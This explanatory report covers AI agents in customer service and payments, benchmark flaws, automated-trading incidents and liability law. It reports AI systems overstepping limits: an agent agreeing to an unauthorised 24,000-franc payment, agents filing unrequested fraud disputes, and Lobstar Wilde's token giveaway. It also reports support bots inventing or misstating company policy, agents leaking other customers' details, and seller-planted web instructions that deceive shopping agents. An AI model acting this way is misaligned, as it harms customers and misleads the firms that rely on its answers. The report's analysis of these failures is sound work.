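The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness or sets their life or health insurance prices. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, developers will have to manage risks, check their data and design the software so that people can oversee it. Lenders and insurers will have to assign trained people to do the overseeing. The high-risk list doesn't include business insurance, so these duties wouldn't apply to an agent that prices a company's cyber cover.

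## Tests and company records of customer service agents

The best language-model agents now complete more than 80 per cent of the tasks in the older standard tests of customer service, but only about half of those in a newer banking test. The older tests are also easier than they look. On the first airline version, a program that did nothing scored slightly higher than GPT-4o. In actual use, Air Canada and the company behind the programming assistant Cursor got into trouble because a bot gave customers false information about company rules.

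### From request to refund

A service agent reads the customer's message, identifies the customer, and looks up the account and the company's policy. It then decides what the policy allows and makes a refund or a change, or refuses. For example, a customer may want to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for cheaper versions, when the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The agent has to explain the rule, tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and submit the return to the order system once she agrees.

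Mistakes cost more when an agent can move money as well as answer questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists errors that agents made in a simulated airline. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The agents made these errors even though, according to the project's page *TAU-bench Airline*, their instructions accidentally included examples from the test.

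### How τ-bench works

The water-bottle task comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 in a simulated airline. A second language model plays the customer, following a brief that the agent can't see and that covers what the customer wants and sometimes her mood.

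When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contained any required figures, here 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking policy, for example by submitting the return before the customer agrees.

The order system blocks some mistakes, such as using a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. But in the airline tasks, the agent has to work out for itself how many bags a passenger must pay for.

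A company also needs to know whether an agent will succeed every time. The researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent with six successes in eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75 per cent. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those attempts, only 15 contain no failure, so its pass^4 is 21 per cent. The benchmark averages these figures over all its tasks.

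If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at every task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row, known as pass^8, is only 43 per cent (0.9⁸). An agent that always passes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90 per cent, but its pass^8 across those tasks is 90 per cent. A company would much rather have the second agent, because it could send the tenth kind of request to its staff.

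GPT-4o fell between these extremes in 2024. It passed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on one attempt and about 25 per cent eight times in a row. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent.

### Scores in 2026

Leading models now routinely pass more than 80 per cent of the tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. τ²-bench introduced the telecoms tasks in 2025. They include steps that only the customer can carry out, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, so the agent has to give the right instructions in the right order.

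In March 2026 Sierra added a much harder test, set in a simulated bank with 698 documents of product details and internal procedures. An average task needs information from about 19 of them. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and wants a higher credit limit. The policies for these requests affect each other, so the agent must handle them in the right order. It must also later refuse a claim that contradicts the rules.

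Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also runs the banking test. By December 2026, the top three models on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* came from different companies and scored within a percentage point of one another.

| Best model on the banking test | Tested by | Tasks passed | Passed four times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | Sierra | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, later in 2026 | Sierra | 37.4% | 20.6% |
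| Qwen3.8 Max, by December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 51.3% | not given |

Some of the rise to 51.3 per cent may come from differences in how the two companies run the test. In Sierra's own figures, reliability improved faster than the average score. After one success at a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed on the next three attempts 55 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.2.

Even when Sierra gave agents the relevant documents in March, the best result was only about 40 per cent, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. Many models also did what the customer wanted and then took an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. These extra actions may go unreported, because a customer who would probably complain about a missing card may not know that she has a dispute to cancel.

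Voice agents, which talk to customers by telephone, do worse than text agents. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, text agents that reason before answering passed about 85 per cent of tasks, and those that don't passed about 54 per cent. Voice agents from three suppliers passed 31 to 51 per cent with clean sound and 26 to 38 per cent with accents, background noise and interruptions. Often the agent misheard a name or an email address and could not identify the caller, so the rest of the task failed. Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's researchers, reported in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason, which would still leave them well behind the best text agents.

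### Full marks for doing nothing

Many airline tasks test whether an agent will refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that ignores the customer also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the original airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. GPT-4o passed about 35 per cent of the airline tasks in the original study.

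*τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton University, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictory policies. Sierra corrected many tasks in its 2026 release after audits by outsiders, including Amazon. Part of the rise in scores since 2024 may therefore come from better answer keys.

In November 2026, an audit by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, *Veritas*, still found weaknesses in 57 of 146 airline and banking tasks. They introduced small errors into the correct solution to each task, by leaving out a step or changing one value. On 33 tasks, the official checker accepted at least one of these incorrect solutions, and on average it caught only 53 per cent of them. The other 24 flawed tasks, all for the airline, required no change to the database, and on 23 of them an agent could get full marks by doing nothing.

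An agent can fail a test because the answer key is wrong, or pass because the check is too lax. A score of 80 per cent therefore doesn't mean 80 per cent of customers would get the right result, and a lead of two or three points is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

Real customers may also be harder to serve than simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports differences in behaviour when people replaced the simulated customers, with the same agent and scoring.

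### Keeping customers' details private

An agent can complete its tasks correctly and still give one customer's details to another. τ-bench doesn't test for this, but *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) includes requests for other customers' details in a wider test of service and sales work. The researchers work for Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, and they filled a copy of that software with invented companies and customers.

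Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 58 per cent of the consumer tasks when the request contained everything it needed, but only 30 per cent when it had to ask a simulated user for missing details. The researchers read 20 of its failed conversations and found that in nine it had not obtained all the necessary information.

In the confidentiality test, users asked for information the agent should withhold, such as another customer's email address or unpublished prices. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers explicitly told the models to decline such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4 to 24 per cent, but its success on legitimate questions fell from 39 to 33 per cent. GPT-4o mini refused most often, at 63 per cent, and its success rate stayed at 8.5 per cent.

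These figures may overstate how often agents would leak data, because an agent that searched for a secret and didn't find it would presumably still be counted as failing to refuse. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. Whichever model a company used, a search tool that returns only the logged-in customer's records would protect other customers' details.

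### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Restricting an agent's tools doesn't prevent it from giving false answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot had misstated the airline's rule to a grieving customer.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out discounts after the trip.

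Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one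 part of the website against another.

On 14 February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was for damages and the rest for interest and fees. Two errors in the tribunal's addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$10 each.

Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. A program with fixed scripts could have displayed the same answer, so the case is weak evidence of how often language models get a policy wrong. Either way, the airline could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to.

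### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming assistant from Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam". The email, quoted by eWeek, described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a bot and that there was no such policy.

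The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, where other users took the email as official and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. About three hours later, a company representative said on Reddit that there was no such policy, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Anysphere did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, so the evidence of cancellations comes from users' posts.

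Air Canada had a correct page that someone could have compared with its chatbot's answer. Cursor's support bot probably had no correct answer to find, because the company was still investigating the cause. The bot should have passed the question to a person. Each τ-bench task has one correct outcome under a written policy, so a high score does little to predict what an agent will do when the policy doesn't cover the question.

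The human name probably made things worse, because a customer who knew a bot had written the email might have asked for confirmation before cancelling.

### What "resolved without a human" can hide

Moffatt got an answer, stopped asking and bought the tickets. A company that records every conversation not transferred to staff as "resolved without a human" would have counted this one as a success.

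Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and transfers 300 to staff. The company can report that the agent resolved 70 per cent. But if 100 of the other 700 customers gave up and 50 left with a wrong answer, the agent solved only 550 problems, or 55 per cent. The company could raise the reported figure by making it harder to reach a person. Customers who gave up might also write again the next day, and each new attempt could count as another resolved conversation.

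Melanie Warrick, a co-founder of a healthcare AI company, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent her the same stock reply, probably written by AI, several times without fixing her problem. She stopped using the product.

Without better figures, it is also hard to learn much from companies that return to human staff. Amiram Shachar, the head of a security company, told Goldman that the payments company Klarna had backed away from replacing all its human service agents after complaints that its chatbot made things up. This is a second-hand account from someone who sells security software, and it doesn't include the number of complaints before or after the change.

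Complaint figures miss some wrong answers, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. A company would learn more by counting the customers who come back with the same problem within a week, and by having staff check a random sample of conversations against the account records. To compare the agent with human staff, the company would also have to assign customers to one or the other at random. Otherwise the agent may look better because it gets the easier questions.

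## Incident reports from automated trading and payments

Regulators have reconstructed three large failures of automated trading almost minute by minute: the Flash Crash of 2010, Knight Capital's in 2012 and Citigroup's in 2022. Investigators can demand records when a trading failure moves public markets, whereas a company decides what to publish about its customer service. None of the three failures involved a language model. Losses by language-model agents with access to money are poorly documented so far. The two clearest cases are both in cryptocurrency, and the evidence comes from press reports, public transaction records and what the agents and their owners chose to post.

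### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal regulators for futures and securities. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary, including the times of these events in New York.

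| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund manager's program starts selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start to sell, and the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
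| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

The contract was the E-Mini, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund manager wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. It set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed, and the program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the same firm combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

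A program that sells a fixed share of recent trading volume can increase the volume it responds to. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much, so they soon resold the program's contracts, often to one another, and every resale counted as volume. If resales push the volume to 30,000 contracts, the program sells 2,700, even though nobody new wants to keep them. In the 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then, the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

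CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is long enough for their software to do this, though too short for most people to decide anything. One event can't rule out that the price would have turned anyway, but the timing makes the pause a very good candidate for the cause.

The trouble then moved to individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programs that paused automatically after a sharp fall. These pauses protected each firm but together removed the buyers. Some sell orders met only "stub quotes", token bids that firms post to satisfy an obligation and don't expect anyone to accept. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consultancy, at 2:46:10, and orders went to other exchanges. Less than two minutes later Accenture traded at one cent,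 while the futures were already rising. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades priced at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level.

### Who or what caused it

CME Group disputed the emphasis on the fund manager's program. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the orders legitimate hedging and said they made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of volume during their execution. The second figure is a weak defence because it largely reflects the share of volume the program was set to sell, and because resales had inflated that volume.

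The program's sales are better compared with purchases by investors who meant to keep what they bought. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors bought about 50,000 contracts, while long-term sellers sold over 80,000. The program made about 35,000 of those sales, more than the difference between the two totals.

But the program sold the other 40,000 in the six minutes after the pause, at more than twice the earlier rate, and prices still rose. The program was large enough to matter, but the fall also depended on buyers having left. According to the trading site NexusFi, the market data firm Nanex put the start at 2:42:44, when it believed one or more large high-frequency traders reached their limits and sold at once. That account fits the official timeline reasonably well and differs mainly in whom it blames. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there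 was "no one culprit", which seems right.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's failure had a much clearer cause. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

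The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. Switching the setting to "yes" would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

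The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading opened, the eighth server began filling customers' orders. Because it had no working counter, it kept trading after the orders were filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete but didn't send this information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order.

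Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. The trades were piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. It removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible first response to a software fault, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router instead.

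Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors were affected too. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings (SEC, 2013).

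The SEC argued that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the incident. That is probably true, but such a check would catch only one kind of mistake. Blocking orders once the account passed its limit would have contained the loss whatever the cause.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of a mistaken $444 billion order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the London times of the incident.

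At 8:54 on a British bank holiday, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares. A tool for building such orders was unavailable, so the trader typed the order in directly and entered 58 million as the number of index units, each worth $7,684.40, instead of as the dollar amount.

The trader then checked the order's value on the screen. That value depended on a price from an outside data feed, which was also unavailable, so the software used a price of minus 1. It multiplied 58 million units by minus 1 and displayed –58,000,000. The trader, who was expecting to see 58 million, carried on.

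At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed all of these with one click. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, should have shown that the order's total value exceeded $100 million. Because the data feed was down, it showed only that the value could not be found.

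A last box showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits on single stocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on entry | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
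| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The amount sold was small partly because the trader had chosen a program that spread the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares fell about 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

The staff who normally watched for such problems were on leave. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and didn't escalate them. As the market fell, staff on the covering desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. Another monitoring team's software filtered out nearly all the suspension alerts, and the team sent its first email at 9:31, after the selling had stopped.

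The trader found the mistake after opening a separate risk system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a position of plus $1.075 billion but saw one of minus $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit, most recently $4 billion, on the total value of an order since 2013. The London desk had no such limit. According to the FCA, one would have stopped any of the order from reaching the market.

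### Language-model agents that lost money

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away all its holdings of the cryptocurrency LOBSTAR. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set it up days earlier with $50,000 and the goal of making $1 million, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). A user on X asked it for 4 SOL, a widely traded cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent replied with a joke and a link to a transfer of 52.4 million LOBSTAR, about 5 per cent of all that existed, according to HodlFM (2026).

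The public blockchain confirms the transfer, but the size of the loss is less clear. The tokens were worth about $442,000 at the market price, but *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) puts their value at the time at roughly $250,000. The recipient sold some of them for about $40,000. Selling so much of a small coin could have lowered its price, so the two higher figures probably exaggerate how much cash the agent could have raised.

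The cause is also uncertain. Whale Alert reports that observers suspected a misplaced decimal point or an interface fault. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance, so that it mistook everything it owned for a recent purchase. In a post quoted by ForkLog (2026), the agent wrote that it had tried to send "four dollars", though the user had asked for 4 SOL. The OECD's public monitor also lists the case, as *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), but software generated that summary from news reports, so it adds no independent evidence.

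In the other case, an agent called aixbt lost about 55.5 ether, worth around $100,000, in March 2025. The agent posted that it had been "baited" into sending the money. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, a member of its team denied this and said a hacker had got into a control panel and queued two malicious replies. If that is correct, the language model wasn't tricked, and the same theft could have happened to a much simpler program. The team had a reason to prefer this explanation, but the agent's account was also unreliable, since it gave the loss as only 30 ether.

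Other reports don't establish that anyone lost money. *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*, a report from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, retells a New York Times story about an American entrepreneur who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs without his authorisation. The retelling leaves out whether he paid.

In late October 2026, Axios reported that large American banks had found AI agents operating in customers' accounts. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), many seemed to be using login details customers had given them, while others appeared to have no permission. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* notes that the reports didn't establish any financial losses.

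This is very little evidence for a technology that firms already allow to make payments. The shops and the café run by Anthropic and Andon Labs have more detailed records, but those were experiments the companies had planned to write about.

### How long it took to notice and stop

| | Flash Crash | Knight Capital | Citigroup | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Program that sold a share of volume | Old code on one server | Number in the wrong box | Disputed |
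| Speed | 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | $1.4 billion sold in 14 minutes | One transfer |
| Size | $4.1 billion order | Loss above $460 million | Loss of $48 million | $250,000 to $442,000 on paper |
| Time to detection | 13 minutes, by the exchange's software | Soon after the opening, but without finding the cause | 11 minutes | After the transfer |
| Time to stop | 13 minutes for the fall, 19 for the program | 45 minutes | 14 minutes | Too late to stop |
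| What stopped it | Five-second pause in trading | Knight's staff | The trader | Nothing |

The times for the Flash Crash run from the start of the sell program. The exchange's software took only about four and a half minutes if counted from 2:41, when the price began to fall steeply.

Knight noticed the problem early but still took the longest to stop it, so faster detection alone would not have saved the firm. Its staff could see the positions but not where they came from, and they kept the router connected while they looked for the fault, which let it keep sending orders.

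Citigroup's trader approved the order on three screens but was also the first to find the mistake. Carelessness only partly explains the approval, because the trader did compare one figure with the expected value, and the software happened to show a false number that matched. The risk system worked better because it calculated the position independently, using trades that had taken place. A person who approves an agent's purchases would likewise do better to check the bank balance than the agent's own summary.

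Citigroup's error and Lobstar Wilde's may also both have come from missing data, if the crash did erase the agent's balance. In both cases the software continued with a wrong figure when it should have stopped. Blocking all orders while a price or balance is missing would have prevented Citigroup's loss, though it would cause some delay when the data feed fails.

Lobstar Wilde made a single transfer that nobody could reverse, so monitoring after the payment would have been too late. Only a check beforehand, such as a cap on the amount or a person's approval, could have helped.

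### What incident reports leave out

Small failures usually become public only when a big one follows. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in May 2018 through a mishandled order. Regulators described both losses as background to the firms' later, larger failures. Other firms have presumably had failures of this size that no regulator has described.

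Regulators also write the official documents to prove a breach, so they look for a control that the firm should have had, and in hindsight they can nearly always find one. Knight and Citigroup both settled, so no court tested the findings. The timings and amounts are probably reliable because they come from detailed records, but claims that one extra check would have prevented the whole incident deserve more caution.

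Cryptocurrency cases stand out among incidents involving language-model agents, partly because anyone can look up a transfer on a blockchain. If a purchasing agent pays a supplier twice, the evidence is in the two companies' private records. The supplier may return the money, and the buyer has little reason to tell anyone.

Ordinary investors' losses may be just as hard to count. Finder's *What happens to your money* reviewed the terms of five platforms that let customers use AI trading agents and found that all five leave the risk of bad decisions with the customer. Robinhood, one of the five, doesn't supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, so the company could probably count at least the mistakes that customers complain about, but it has no obvious reason to publish the number.

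Even less is published about near misses. Citigroup's New York desk had its limit on total order value for nine years before the London error. If the limit blocked several mistaken orders in that time, those cases would be some of the best evidence available that such limits work, but neither regulator's account of the London error mentions any such cases.

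## Court rulings and statutes on who answers for an agent

The person or firm that uses an AI agent, rather than the company that supplies it, usually bears the cost of its mistakes. Contract law generally holds users to the deals their agents make, and a bank seldom has to refund a customer who gave the agent her own card. In August 2026 an American appeals court decided that when a shopping agent visits a website, the visitor is the user, not the company that built the agent. Some newer laws can make suppliers liable, but mainly for injuries and damaged property rather than lost money.

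### When a program makes a contract

A human agent can bind a principal because the law treats both as persons. The agent agrees to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty, but software cannot agree to anything or owe loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US agency law, calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction unexpectedly.

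This matters when an agent exceeds its mandate. If an employee with a $300 limit orders a $900 printer, the employer can refuse to pay when the seller had no good reason to think the employee had that authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so an order placed through it binds the employer unless the law of mistake excuses the employer.

American electronic-transactions law reaches much the same result. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what either was doing. The Act attributes an electronic message to a person if sending it was that person's act, and the official commentary treats the acts of a person's program as the person's own. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by programs if the program's action is "legally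 attributable to the person to be bound". A user whose agent was taken over by a hacker could argue that this condition was not met.

The uniform act also lets someone who mistypes an order to a shop's program cancel the order if the program gave her no chance to correct the mistake. But this rule covers only a person's own errors in dealing with someone else's software, so a customer whose own agent misread her has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

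The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations trade law commission UNCITRAL, covers unexpected actions by automated systems. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. If an agent ordered 4,000 boxes of paper for an office that had always bought ten, a seller who noticed the jump probably couldn't insist on the sale, but an order for 14 boxes would stand. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, so for now this is mostly a guide for legislators.

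### Whose knowledge counts as the program's

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal faced the difficult question of what a seller "knew" when programs did both the buying and the selling.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the price data it used to fill its order book. B2C2's program used a default price when it detected too few orders, so it offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software bought at roughly that price while automatically closing the positions of two customers who had borrowed to trade. B2C2 gained more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

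Nobody at either company knew about the trades when they happened. The majority of the court reasoned that because both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. The contracts would fail if he had written the default price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and had meant to profit from that. The court found that he had not, and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

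One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have considered whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Mance's test suits language-model agents better. A language model can answer the same request differently on different days, and no programmer chose the price it offers. If courts looked only at what the programmer had in mind, they would usually find nothing relevant, and even absurd deals would stand. However, his test could make traders less sure that a completed deal will last. That matters most in fast markets and much less in procurement, where a seller can ring the buyer before shipping 4,000 boxes.

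### A $900 purchase on a $300 instruction

Suppose a customer gives an agent her card details and tells it to buy a camera for no more than $300, but it buys one for $900. The seller delivers what the agent ordered, and no thief is involved. If the contract binds her, she may still hope her bank will refund the extra $600.

| Payment | Main rules | Who probably bears the extra $600 |
|---|---|---|
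| US consumer's debit card | Regulation E | The consumer |
| US consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The consumer |
| US firm's bank transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The firm, unless the bank ignored an agreed limit |
| UK or EU consumer's card | Payment services and consumer law | Nobody, if she returns the camera in time |

Regulation E covers electronic payments from American consumers' bank accounts. A payment is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Suppose a consumer's AI agent goes beyond her instructions and buys her a $900 camera. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so if the agent is her tool, she made the payment herself. She could argue that the agent's provider made it, but she gave the provider her card details. The official commentary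 makes a consumer fully liable when someone she trusted with a card goes beyond her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. She would also find it hard to show that she got no benefit, because she has the camera.

Regulation Z limits a credit-card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as authorised if the person using the card had "apparent authority". Our customer gave the agent a working card, and the seller could not see the $300 limit in her instructions. She could dispute the charge if the goods had not arrived as agreed, but they did. Card networks can promise cardholders more than the law requires, and a seller may accept a return out of goodwill.

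Firms have less protection than consumers. Regulation E doesn't apply to business accounts, and Article 4A governs most business bank transfers. Under Article 4A, if the firm and its bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm usually has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. The firm can avoid this by proving that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got in through a source it controlled. A firm that connected the agent to its own account could hardly prove that.

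But the bank must also respect written limits the firm has placed on its payment orders. Under a separate rule in Article 4A, if an order is too large by mistake and the bank failed to carry out an agreed check that would have caught the error, the firm owes only the amount it intended. A $300 cap that the bank has agreed to enforce could therefore save the firm $600, but the same cap would save it nothing if it appeared only in the agent's instructions.

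British and EU law treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A record that someone used the right credentials doesn't prove consent by itself. The payer normally loses at most £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU from an unauthorised payment, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

Another European rule fits the camera purchase better. When a payment goes through the seller, as card payments do, the payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if she had not agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. The customer would cite her $300 limit, and the bank would reply that the agent had accepted an exact price of $900 at the checkout. Her claim would then depend largely on whether the agent's click counts as her agreement. If she had confirmed the payment herself on a screen showing $900, as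 European security rules often require, her claim would be weak.

Her simplest remedy is to send the camera back, which doesn't involve a bank. Consumers in Britain and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though she might have to pay the postage. This right wouldn't help with a flight or a concert ticket, and businesses don't have it.

Fraud makes the outcome less predictable. If a thief steals the card details and spends $900, the payment is clearly unauthorised. It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorised when a dishonest seller hides instructions on a web page, because the customer's own agent makes the payment and no credentials are stolen. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a bank transfer. Those rules were written for deceived humans, and it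 is unclear whether they would cover a deceived agent.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Even if a customer accepts these risks, a shop may block her agent. The leading case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity whose optional assistant can shop for the user.

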